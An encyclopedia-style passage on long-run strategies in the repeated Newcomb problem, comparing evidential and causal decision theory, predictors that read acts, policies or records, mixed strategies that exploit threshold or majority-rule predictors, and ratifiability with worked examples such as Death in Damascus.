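# Long-run strategies in the repeated Newcomb problem

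## Newcomb's problem, once and repeated

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Another party predicts whether the agent will take one box or two, and uses the prediction to decide what to put in one of the boxes. The agent then chooses. The physicist William Newcomb stated the problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since. In the repeated version, the same agent faces the choice repeatedly, with a new prediction each time.

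### The boxes and the two arguments

A transparent box holds K = $1,000, and an opaque box holds either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. If it expects one-boxing, it puts M in the opaque box, and if it expects two-boxing, it leaves that box empty. Nobody can change the contents after that. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right.

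| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that, in each column of the table, the bottom row pays $1,000 more than the top row, so taking both pays more whatever the predictor expected. An act that does better than another in every possible state of the world dominates it, and it seems foolish to choose a dominated act. The argument for taking one box is that a skilled predictor has very probably foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes both boxes very probably leaves with $1,000, and an agent who takes one very probably leaves with $1,000,000.

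Newcomb himself would have taken one box, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Nozick read the letters sent in response to Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American, and Gardner published Nozick's comments in 1974 as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 also favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the other 22 proposed cheating or rejected the problem as impossible.

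Many of those readers replied that dominance is a safe guide only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, and that here they do, because a full box is much more likely given one-boxing. Nozick had considered this reply in his own essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot alter who the father was. He concludes that the act must influence the state, and that a mere change in our estimate of the state is not enough. He cautions, though, that a clear case does not settle a hard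 one until somebody explains why the hard one is less clear. The comparison also suits a single choice much better than a series, because a man's parentage is settled once, whereas the repeated game has a new opaque box every round.

### Two theories of expected value

The two arguments correspond to two ways of computing an act's expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each state by the probability that it would hold if the agent were to perform the act. Write a for the act, s for the state (opaque box full or empty) and u(a, s) for the payoff in the table:

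EDT value of a = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT value of a = Σₛ P(s would hold if a were done) × u(a, s)

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the distinction in the 1970s, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the EDT value as a measure of an act's auspiciousness, or how good the news of the act would be, and the CDT value as a measure of its efficacy. Sjölander (2026) restates both in statistical terms in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. For a population of agents, the EDT value is the average utility among those who in fact do a, and the CDT value is the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made everyone do a.

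Let the accuracy R be the probability that the prediction is right, given the act taken, and suppose that R is the same for both acts. The EDT values are then

- one box: R × M
- both boxes: K + (1 − R) × M

With R = 0.9 they come to $900,000 and $101,000, so EDT favours one box by a wide margin. To find where its verdict flips, set R × M greater than K + (1 − R) × M and solve for R:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

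With the standard prizes, the right-hand side is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold rises to 0.55.

Under CDT, the act has no influence on a prediction already made, so the probability that the box is full is the same number q whichever act the agent is considering. Taking one box is worth q × M, and taking both is worth q × M + K. The difference is $1,000 whatever the values of q and R, so the agent should take both boxes. An agent who is 90 per cent sure that the box is full compares $900,000 with $901,000, and one who is 90 per cent sure that it is empty compares $100,000 with $101,000.

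The 0.5005 figure depends on two assumptions. The first, which Nozick pointed out to readers who had worked out the cutoff themselves, is that utility rises in proportion to money. The second, from Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), is that the accuracy stays at R given everything else the agent knows while deliberating. Neal illustrates how this can fail with a quiz-show story, borrowed from other authors, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Even EDT then recommends taking the $1,000 as well. An agent on its five-hundredth round knows a good deal about its own habits, and it may be in the same position if the predictor relies on them.

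Writers disagree about how accurate the predictor must be for the problem to be puzzling. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and notes that much of the literature treats 90 per cent as accurate enough. Neal himself thinks taking both boxes is the right choice against any predictor that could be built today, which would work from statistical patterns in groups of people. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that a participant who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If he is right, the method of prediction matters as well as its accuracy, and a single number R does not describe the method.

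### Acts and policies

The most common complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had they taken both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation of the two views. A rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

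The truce depends on a distinction between an act and a policy. An act is what the agent does in one round, and a policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each possible act. An act cannot cause a prediction made before it, but the policy easily can, since the agent may have had that policy for years.

Sjölander quantifies this by imagining a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory, through education for instance, and who wants the highest average utility. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Provided that EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box, CDT gives the better average only if Δ is less than K/M, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability R about either population. Then it predicts two-boxing with probability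 R for CDT agents and 1 − R for EDT agents, so Δ = 2R − 1, which exceeds K/M exactly when R exceeds 0.5005. This is the same threshold above which EDT recommends one box, so one-boxers do better on average whenever R is above it, as long as the predictor responds to the sort of agent it faces. If it does not, Δ is zero and two-boxers average $1,000 more.

### What repetition adds

In each round of the repeated problem, the predictor makes a new prediction and fills a new pair of boxes, and the agent's payoffs add up across rounds. There may also be a record of the agent's earlier choices. Nozick's single-choice version includes a record of the predictor's correct forecasts, but it serves only to convince the agent that the predictor is accurate. In a repeated game, the predictor can also base its predictions on the record.

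Statements of the one-shot problem usually exclude any incentive to influence later predictions. Neal explicitly stipulates that only the money from a single episode counts and that participants have no motive to influence what anyone will predict about them later. He remarks that this probably means nobody may take part twice. The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 but thought it was foreign to the spirit of the problem. The reason for the exclusion is that if two-boxing today makes the predictor expect two-boxing tomorrow, it affects what goes into tomorrow's opaque box, which gives a causal theorist an ordinary causal reason to take only the opaque box today.

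Repetition without that link changes much less. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against a predictor that is right with probability 0.9 in every round, whatever the agent does and whatever it did before. An agent who always takes one box can expect $90 million in total, and one who always takes both can expect $10.1 million. The causal argument still applies despite these totals. In each round, the boxes' contents were fixed before the agent chose, so the one-boxer left $1,000 behind each time, or $100,000 over the whole series.

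Still, repetition weakens one old objection to one-boxing. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Gardner printed in part, complained that the one-boxer does not compute the payoffs open to a given individual, but only compares the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take both. This objection has some force when the choice is made only once. Over many rounds, however, an individual can take one box for a year and both boxes for a year, then compare their own average payoffs. The two theories still disagree about whether this comparison gives a reason for the next choice.

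### Mixing, equilibrium and averages

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses between acts at random with set probabilities. Here a single number p, the probability of taking one box, describes it, and p = 1 and p = 0 are the two pure strategies. Nozick discouraged mixing by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise. Neal finds this stipulation unmotivated and gives an example without it. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of anyone's randomisation. It expects one-boxing from the first group and two-boxing from the second, and is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the opaque box is full. Since the prediction is then certain to be right if she takes one box and certain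 to be wrong if she takes both, the single figure R no longer describes her situation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Newcomb's problem doesn't state the predictor's aims, so the concept applies only if we give the predictor some. If it earns a reward for each correct prediction, two-boxing paired with a prediction of two-boxing is an equilibrium, in which the agent receives K. One-boxing paired with a prediction of one-boxing is not an equilibrium, because the agent could take both boxes instead and add K to its million. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) therefore calls the dominance argument "Nashian" and contrasts it with reasoning that assumes the prediction is correct.

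A stream of payoffs also needs a single measure. The long-run average payoff is the mean per round as the number of rounds grows without limit, and V(p) denotes its value when the agent follows policy p throughout. The discounted payoff is x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …, where xₙ is the payoff in round n and the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, so each round counts less than the one before. Multiplying this total by 1 − δ puts it on the same scale as an average. The two measures can give different weights to a one-time event. A single windfall of $1,000,000 in the first round adds nothing to the long-run average, but with δ = 0.9 it adds $100,000 to the scaled discounted payoff.

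An agent might keep to a policy for years because no other policy has a higher average payoff, or because, given that policy, no single act would pay better (the property that philosophers call ratifiability). A policy can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, as the one-boxer with $90 million and $100,000 of regrets suggests. How much the conditions differ depends on whether the predictor's forecast tracks the act, the probabilities behind it or the record of past choices. Whether a strategy for the repeated problem is stable therefore depends on both the sense of stability and the kind of predictor.

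## What the predictor reads and what each strategy earns

Suppose an agent rolls a die before each round and takes both boxes only if it shows a six. A predictor might foresee each roll, or it might know only that the agent takes one box five times in six. It might also know nothing about the die and have only a record of the agent's earlier choices. The agent's earnings depend on which kind of predictor it faces, even if its strategy stays the same.

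### Acts, probabilities and records

An act-reading predictor's prediction matches the act taken with a fixed probability R, even if a die selected the act. A policy-reading predictor responds to p, the agent's probability of taking one box, but cannot foresee the outcome of the randomisation. A record-reading predictor forecasts from the agent's past choices, so each act can change later forecasts.

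Game theorists also distinguish between foreseeing an act and knowing its probability. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study games in which Alice can pay to analyse a robot that will act on Bob's behalf. She learns which act the robot will choose in what they call pure-strategy simulation, but only the robot's probabilities in mixed-strategy simulation. In their example, the robot plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses each move with probability 1/3. Pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every game, while mixed-strategy simulation gives her no useful information.

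Their main example is a trust game similar in structure to Newcomb's problem. Alice can lend Bob $100,000 or walk away with no gain or loss. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If the robot defects, it steals her $100,000. When Alice sees only the probabilities, she still expects to gain by lending to a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Bob can lower the cooperation rate to 100/120, or five times in six, where she just breaks even. Leaving out the fee Alice pays for the analysis, and assuming she lends when indifferent, Bob then averages $33,333 instead of $20,000. If she could foresee the robot's act, she would refuse the loan whenever it was about to defect, and the same robot would earn Bob only $16,667 on average.

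The agent in Newcomb's problem is in Bob's position. It wants the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the opaque box, but it also wants to take the extra $1,000 as often as it can without changing that expectation.

Whether a predictor can foresee the agent's act or only its policy depends partly on where the agent gets its randomness. Neal imagines a participant who resolves to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The participant has never added them up, so to them this is as good as a coin flip, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts in detail might foresee the result. Physical randomness is harder to foresee. When a reader objected that quantum mechanics would make even an exact copy of a person choose differently, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* that the predictor only needs to calculate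 the probabilities of the choice. This saves the puzzle, but such a predictor knows only the agent's policy.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note that most statements of the problem assume a predictor that forecasts the agent's act with some fixed accuracy. They consider a predictor that reads the agent's policy more realistic for AI systems, because a program can act pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code can work out the distribution it draws from. A predictor that also had the seed of the random-number generator could predict every act.

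### Average payoff against an act-reading predictor

Let the agent follow the same p in every round. In a fraction p of the rounds it takes only the opaque box. An act-reading predictor has filled that box with probability R, so these rounds pay R × M on average. In the remaining rounds the agent takes both boxes and is sure of K. It also gets M if the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing, which has probability 1 − R. The long-run average payoff is therefore

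V(p) = pRM + (1 − p)[(1 − R)M + K]

The graph of this function is a straight line between the payoff of always two-boxing and the payoff of always one-boxing, so no mixture can beat the better of the two. With R = 0.9 and the standard prizes, always one-boxing averages $900,000, always two-boxing averages $101,000, and tossing a fair coin each round averages $500,500. The slope of the line is (2R − 1)M − K. When R = 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 0.5005 with the standard prizes, the slope is zero and every policy earns the same. This is also the accuracy above which EDT recommends one-boxing in a single round.

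Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which payoffs may depend on the agent's act but not on the policy that produced it. The agent therefore gains nothing by randomising. The predictor responds to whichever act results, so randomising only selects which of two fixed average payoffs the agent gets.

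### Average payoff against a policy-reading predictor

A policy-reading predictor can respond to p in many ways. The response function f(p) is the probability that it fills the opaque box when the agent's policy is p. The agent takes the opaque box in every round, either alone or together with the transparent one, so it receives M whenever the predictor has filled it. It also receives K in the rounds when it takes both. Hence

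V(p) = M f(p) + K(1 − p)

This formula assumes that the agent chooses with the same p that the predictor read. If the agent could show the predictor a p of 1 and then take both boxes, the predictor would not be reading its policy. The formula also assumes that the response depends only on p. Sjölander makes an equivalent assumption when he extends his analysis to agents who randomise. He assumes that any two decision theories equally likely to lead to two-boxing are also equally likely to produce a two-boxing prediction.

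Some policy-reading predictors pay exactly what an act-reading predictor does. Suppose that the predictor draws an imaginary act from the agent's policy, then forecasts that act with probability R and the other act with probability 1 − R. Its response function is

f(p) = Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p)

and the average payoff becomes

V(p) = M[Rp + (1 − R)(1 − p)] + K(1 − p) = pRM + (1 − p)[(1 − R)M + K]

This is the same as the act-reader's formula for every value of p, but the individual rounds differ. Suppose R = 0.9 and the agent tosses a fair coin. Against the act-reader, the agent finds the opaque box full in 90 per cent of the rounds in which it takes one box and in 10 per cent of those in which it takes both. Against the policy-reader, it finds the box full half the time, whichever act it takes. The overall average is $500,500 with both predictors. But if the agent averaged its earnings separately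 for each act, two-boxing would average $799,000 less than one-boxing against the act-reader and $1,000 more against the policy-reader. The two predictors therefore give the same V(p) but different act values Q(a, p), which matter for whether a policy is stable.

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated a predictor with this response function, which they write in an algebraically equivalent form. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot put sensible probabilities on all their hypotheses. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. In the Newcomb test, the large prize was 10 and the small one 1, so the optimal strategy switches from two boxes to one at an accuracy of R = 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55. The agent took both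 boxes below that accuracy and one box above it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the calculated optimum. At exactly 0.55, every one-boxing rate earns 5.5.

The paper presents this as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory over the classical theories, but the test was easy. The researchers gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". At each step the agent computed the expected value of each policy in a list of candidates and chose the best. The 1,000 episodes only averaged out chance. When an agent knows its environment exactly, the worst case and the ordinary expected value coincide, so any agent that maximised V(p) from the same information would have behaved the same way. The simulation confirms that evaluating whole policies leads to one-boxing against this predictor. Since V(p) is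 again a straight line, the simulation could not show whether an agent would find a profitable mixture in Newcomb's problem.

### When a mixture earns more

Mixing can only raise the average above that of both pure strategies if the response function is not a straight line. To see when it does, suppose that the agent lowers p by a small amount d. It collects the small prize in an extra fraction d of its rounds, which adds Kd to the average. The chance of a full box falls by about f′(p) × d, where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, and this costs M f′(p)d. Lowering p is worthwhile as long as

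f′(p) < K/M

With the standard prizes, the right-hand side is 0.001, so the agent gains by two-boxing slightly more often only where the predictor hardly reacts to the increase.

Sjölander derives the same comparison. Always taking one box is the best policy if the slope is above K/M everywhere, and always taking both is best if the slope is below K/M everywhere. Between these extremes, he says, the best policy is the one at which the slope equals K/M. The simulation uses a straight-line response with slope 2R − 1, so one of the first two cases applies except at the switching accuracy.

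Suppose an agent takes one box every time and f(1) = 1. If the slope of f at p = 1 is less than K/M, the agent can raise its average above M by two-boxing some of the time. A predictor can make small deviations unprofitable by reacting sharply to them, regardless of how it treats agents whose p is far from 1.

The simplest response is proportional, f(p) = p. Neal attributes it to a book by Aaronson, in which a predictor that expects the agent to randomise with probability p fills the box with probability p. Bell and colleagues use the same rule in their own version of Newcomb's problem, with small stakes of M = 10 and K = 5. A predictor could implement it by drawing one act from the agent's policy and forecasting that. The average payoff is

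V(p) = Mp + K(1 − p)

which rises with p because M is larger than K. With the small stakes it equals 5 + 5p, so the agent does best always to take one box and earn 10. An agent that one-boxes nine times in ten gets only 9.5, since each two-boxing round adds 5 but the predictor's response to the habit costs 10.

### Thresholds and ties

A policy-reading predictor that wants to name the likelier act would use a threshold instead. It fills the box if p is above 1/2 and leaves it empty if p is below 1/2. Above the threshold, the response is completely flat, so the agent pays nothing for two-boxing more often until it reaches one half. Its average is

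- M + K(1 − p) if p is above 1/2
- K(1 − p) if p is below 1/2

With the standard prizes, p = 0.6 earns $1,000,400, p = 0.51 earns $1,000,490 and p = 0.501 earns $1,000,499. The payoff at p = 1/2 depends on how the predictor settles ties. If it fills the box, p = 1/2 is optimal and earns $1,000,500. If it leaves the box empty, p = 1/2 earns only $500, and there is no optimal policy because for any p above 1/2, a value slightly closer to 1/2 earns more.

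Kovařík and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour, which lets Bob go all the way down to five in six. More generally, Bell and colleagues state that some policy always achieves the highest average when payoffs vary continuously with the policy, but that there may be no such policy if the response jumps. In practice, the agent loses little by stopping just short of the jump.

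A more serious worry is that the agent may be wrong about where the threshold lies. Suppose it chooses p = 0.51 and there is a probability e that the predictor demands more than this and leaves the box empty every time. The agent's expected average is then (1 − e)M + 0.49K, compared with M for always taking one box. With the standard prizes, the mixture is better only if e is less than 0.00049, or about one chance in 2,000, because the agent loses almost $1 million a round if it misjudges the threshold and gains at most $500 a round if it judges correctly. At the small stakes of 10 and 5, it can accept a risk of nearly one in four.

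### Nozick's clause on randomisers

Under Nozick's rule, an agent that randomises finds the opaque box empty, whether it flips a coin or decides by something like the colour of the next object it sees. As a response function, the rule is f(1) = 1 and f(p) = 0 for every smaller p. An agent that always takes one box earns M per round, and any other agent averages K(1 − p), so the best policy is always to take one box. An agent that took one box in 999 rounds out of 1,000 would average $1 per round, far less than the $1,000 earned by an agent that always takes both.

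Neal argues that, because randomising is a common strategy in games, the clause against it is as odd as a rule that the predictor withholds the million if the participant's reasoning ever involves logarithms. His complaint is fair for the single choice, where he thinks participants seldom have a reason to randomise anyway. In the repeated game, the clause is useful only with some predictors. If the predictor has a threshold at 1/2, the clause stops the agent from collecting both the million and the $1,000 in nearly half of its rounds, but it is unnecessary with an act-reader because mixing earns nothing extra.

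Taken literally, the clause would be very hard to apply, because a predictor would need to tell an agent with p = 0.9999 from one with p = 1. A much weaker ability is enough for the same result. Let the predictor draw n independent acts from the agent's policy and fill the box only if every one of them is one-boxing. Then f(p) = pⁿ, and

V(p) = M pⁿ + K(1 − p)

This function is a straight line when n = 1 and curves upwards when n is larger, so its highest value is always at one of the two ends, which are K for always two-boxing and M for always one-boxing. Since M is larger than K, the agent should always take one box. With three draws and the small stakes, one-boxing nine times in ten earns 7.79, compared with 10 for always one-boxing.

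### Predicting by majority

The same three draws have a different effect if the predictor goes by the majority. Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations of the participant, each of which takes one box with probability p, and fills the box if at least two of them do. Exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. Adding these gives

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

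This function is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flat near p = 0 and p = 1, where a single stray draw cannot change the majority. Its slope is 6p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 1, so an agent that always takes one box can do better by occasionally taking both.

With M = 10 and K = 5, the slope must equal 0.5, which means p(1 − p) = 1/12. One solution is p = 1/2 + √(1/6), or about 0.908, where the predictor fills the box with probability 0.976. The agent then earns 9.76 from the opaque box and 0.46 from the transparent one, for a total of 10.22 per round, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. The other solution, p ≈ 0.092, is the worst policy of all. It earns 4.78, less than the 5 from always taking both boxes, because the agent sometimes gives up the small prize but not often enough to influence the majority. Sjölander's condition that the slope equal K/M therefore identifies candidates,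 and the agent still has to compare their payoffs with each other and with those of the pure strategies.

With the standard prizes the slope has to fall to 0.001, and the best p is about 0.99983, so the agent two-boxes about once in 6,000 rounds. This adds nearly 17 cents per round from the transparent box and costs about 8 cents per round in lost millions, for an average of $1,000,000.08. Neal concedes that a gain of eight cents may seem underwhelming, but he only wants to show that randomising can help.

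The gain is this small because three draws estimate p poorly. Bell and colleagues remark that a predictor with an agent's source code may be unable to extract the exact probabilities but can always estimate them by sampling, and that its response will then vary continuously with the policy. The more draws it takes, the closer a majority rule comes to a threshold at 1/2. The worked figures below assume an odd number of independent draws from the agent's policy, so there are no ties. The accuracy column gives the proportion of correct predictions when the agent follows the best policy for the small stakes.

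| Draws | Best p (M = 10, K = 5) | Average payoff | Accuracy | Best p (standard prizes) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.908 | 10.22 | 0.889 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 10.48 | 0.828 | 0.9942 | $1,000,003.87 |
| 101 | 0.616 | 11.83 | 0.614 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |
| Exact threshold | just above 0.5 | just under 12.5 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 | just under $1,000,500 |

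The agent gains as the predictor learns more about it. With a single draw, the risk of an empty box is proportional to how often the agent two-boxes. With 101 draws, the predictor can be almost certain that an agent with p = 0.7 usually takes one box, so under the majority rule it fills the box almost every time. The agent benefits because this rule treats an agent that usually one-boxes the same as one that always does. If the predictor filled the box only when all 101 draws were one-boxing, any departure from one-boxing would greatly reduce the agent's earnings.

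### How mixing lowers the predictor's accuracy

A policy-reading predictor cannot always be right about an agent that randomises in a way it cannot foresee. If it knows p exactly, it does best by always predicting the more likely act, and it is then right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Other rules generally do worse. Under the proportional response, the prediction is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which falls to 1/2 when the agent tosses a fair coin.

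The predictor's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy given a participant's group and choice. In Neal's example, members of one group take one box with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2. The predictor is right for 80 per cent of each group, but a member of the first group knows that it is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. This violates Neal's requirement that the predictor's accuracy, given the act, not depend on anything else the participant knows.

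Neal therefore proposes the weaker condition that the participant's knowledge must not change the overall probability of a correct prediction across both acts. The first group meets this condition, since 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. The second group also meets it, because the prediction is right in exactly the 80 per cent of cases where the participant takes both boxes.

Neal does not calculate what the two groups would earn over many rounds, but the formula for V(p) gives their averages. The predictor always fills the box for the first group, whose members average $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,000,200 per round. It never fills the box for the second group, whose members average 0.8 × $1,000 = $800. Members of the first group average $200 more than someone who always takes one box and always finds the million, and the difference comes entirely from rounds in which the predictor was wrong.

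This holds more generally. If the predictor always fills the box, it is right in a fraction p of the rounds, and the agent earns M + K(1 − p). To keep the predictor's accuracy at R or above, p must be at least R, so the average cannot exceed

M + K(1 − R)

The same ceiling applies if the predictor sometimes leaves the box empty. A round pays more than M only if the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full. The predictor is wrong in every such round, so these rounds make up at most a fraction 1 − R of the total, and each pays only K more than M. Against a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy, an agent can therefore average at most $10 a round more than $1,000,000, however it randomises. At 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is $100 more.

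The agent can reach the ceiling only if all the errors are in its favour. Suppose an act-reading predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever act the agent takes. The best policy is then always to take one box, which averages $800,000 because every error leaves the agent with an empty box. Neal's first group also faces a predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time, but its members average $1,000,200 because the errors occur only when they take both boxes.

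Neal mentions, but does not pursue, another way to score the predictor. If an observer can see p, a forecast of one-boxing could count as correct whenever p is at least 1/2, whatever the agent then does. By that standard, a predictor with a threshold at 1/2 is always correct against an agent whose p is 0.51, even though the agent takes both boxes, and finds the million there, in 49 of every 100 rounds.

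## Stable strategies and indifference conditions

Suppose an agent tracks the average payoff of each act separately and finds that, under its current policy, two-boxing has the higher average. It then seems to have a reason to two-box more often, even if doing so would lower the chance of a full box later. An agent with a ratifiable policy never has a reason of this kind.

### Strong and weak ratifiability

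The act value Q(a, p) is the expected payoff of act a in a round where the agent follows policy p, even if p rarely or never selects a. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act it uses has the highest act value under that policy, and weakly ratifiable if all the acts it uses have the same act value. Weak ratifiability places no condition on acts the policy never selects, so any policy that always selects the same act is weakly ratifiable.

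With the small stakes and the proportional response f(p) = p, for example, always one-boxing is weakly but not strongly ratifiable. A committed one-boxer gets 10 every round but would have got 15 in any one of them by taking both boxes. An agent that never tried two-boxing would have no record of the 15, which is why the weak version matters for agents that learn from experience. Philosophers who say just "ratifiability" mean something close to the strong version.

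The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey, who set out an evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Newcomb's problem convinced him that his theory sometimes picked the wrong act, and he added a further test in the second edition (1983). *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) reports his advice to choose what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Someone who has decided on one box expects it to be full, and so thinks taking both would be better. Someone who has decided on both expects that box to be empty and still prefers to take both, so only two-boxing passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeffrey later conceded that the test does not make the evidential theory agree with the causal one in every case. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that a more recent attempt to reconcile the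 two theories also needs questionable assumptions.

Paul Weirich and William Harper moved the test into causal decision theory in the mid-1980s. Weirich observed that the rule to maximise expected utility is incomplete when carrying out an option would change the expected utilities. According to Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Harper's remedy combined the causal rule with Jeffrey's test and the mixed strategies of game theory. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, first supposes that you choose an option and adjusts your beliefs about the other party accordingly. He then holds those beliefs fixed and compares what each alternative would bring about. The option is ratifiable if no alternative does better.

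Harper's test and Bell's definition can disagree when the predictor reads acts. With the standard prizes and R = 0.9, one-boxing has the higher act value whatever the policy, so the policy of always one-boxing is ratifiable by Bell's definition. Under Harper's test, an agent who supposes that it will one-box holds fixed its belief that the opaque box is probably full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing fails the test. The two agree when the predictor reads policies, because once the policy is given, the act carries no further information about the prediction. The examples below assume a policy-reader.

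### The indifference condition

Write Q₁(p) and Q₂(p) for the values of two acts, where p is the probability of the first. Suppose the predictor has responded to p, and the agent considers using some other probability r for this round only. Its expected payoff would be

r Q₁(p) + (1 − r) Q₂(p)

This is a weighted average of the two act values, so it cannot exceed the larger of them, and it reaches the larger only if all the weight is on acts with that value. A policy is therefore strongly ratifiable exactly when every act it uses with positive probability has the same act value, and no unused act has a higher one. Weak ratifiability keeps only the first half of this condition. With two acts, there are three cases to check:

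- p = 1 is ratifiable if Q₁(1) is at least Q₂(1)
- p = 0 is ratifiable if Q₂(0) is at least Q₁(0)
- a mixture is ratifiable if Q₁(p) = Q₂(p)

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability of one-boxing. Against a policy-reader with response function f(p), one-boxing is worth M f(p) and two-boxing is worth M f(p) + K. Two-boxing is better by K at every p, so no mixture satisfies the indifference condition, and the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box (p = 0). This holds for every response function, including the majority rules under which the agent can average more than M by mixing. With a proportional response and the small stakes, the ratifiable policy earns 5 per round and the optimal policy earns 10.

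### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus is the standard example of a decision in which neither act is stable. A man knows that Death will look for him tonight in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. Whether the man decides to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, his decision is evidence that Death will come to that city, so the other city looks safer.

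Bell and colleagues give the man 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and assume that Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. Let p now be the probability of staying in Damascus. Then

- Damascus is worth 10(1 − p)
- Aleppo is worth 10p

The two cities have equal expected payoffs only at p = 1/2, where each is worth 5. Neither pure policy is ratifiable, because a man who always goes to the same city gets 0 when the other city would have given him 10. The long-run average, V(p) = 20p(1 − p), is also highest at p = 1/2, so the ratifiable policy is optimal here. This depends on Death being unable to foresee how the coin lands.

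In an asymmetric version, the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. Damascus is still worth 10(1 − p), but Aleppo is now worth 5(1 − p) + 10p, or 5 + 5p. Setting the two equal gives p = 1/3. The man should therefore go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives him an average of 20/3, or about 6.67. He would average 6.25 with an even split, 5 if he always went to Aleppo, and 0 if he always stayed in Damascus. He goes to Aleppo more often because he still gets 5 if Death finds him there, and at this frequency Death's more frequent visits to Aleppo exactly offset that advantage.

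Harper applies the same reasoning to a problem that Reed Richter raised as an objection to causal decision theory. You and a partner each choose between two acts, and you expect your partner to choose as you do. You get 10 if you both take the first act, 100 if your choices differ, and lose 1,000 if you both take the second. Richter thought you should take the first act to avoid the heavy loss. Harper assumes that your partner also copies your probabilities. If p is the probability of taking the first act, that act is worth 100 − 90p and the second is worth 1,100p − 1,000. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.9244, and mixing the acts at that probability gives an expected payoff of 16.8. That is better than the 10 from always taking the first act, even though the mixture occasionally leads to the heavy loss.

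### A game against a copy

The indifference condition can have several solutions. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, two players each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The agent and its opponent draw their acts from the same policy. If that policy chooses a with probability p, a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p.

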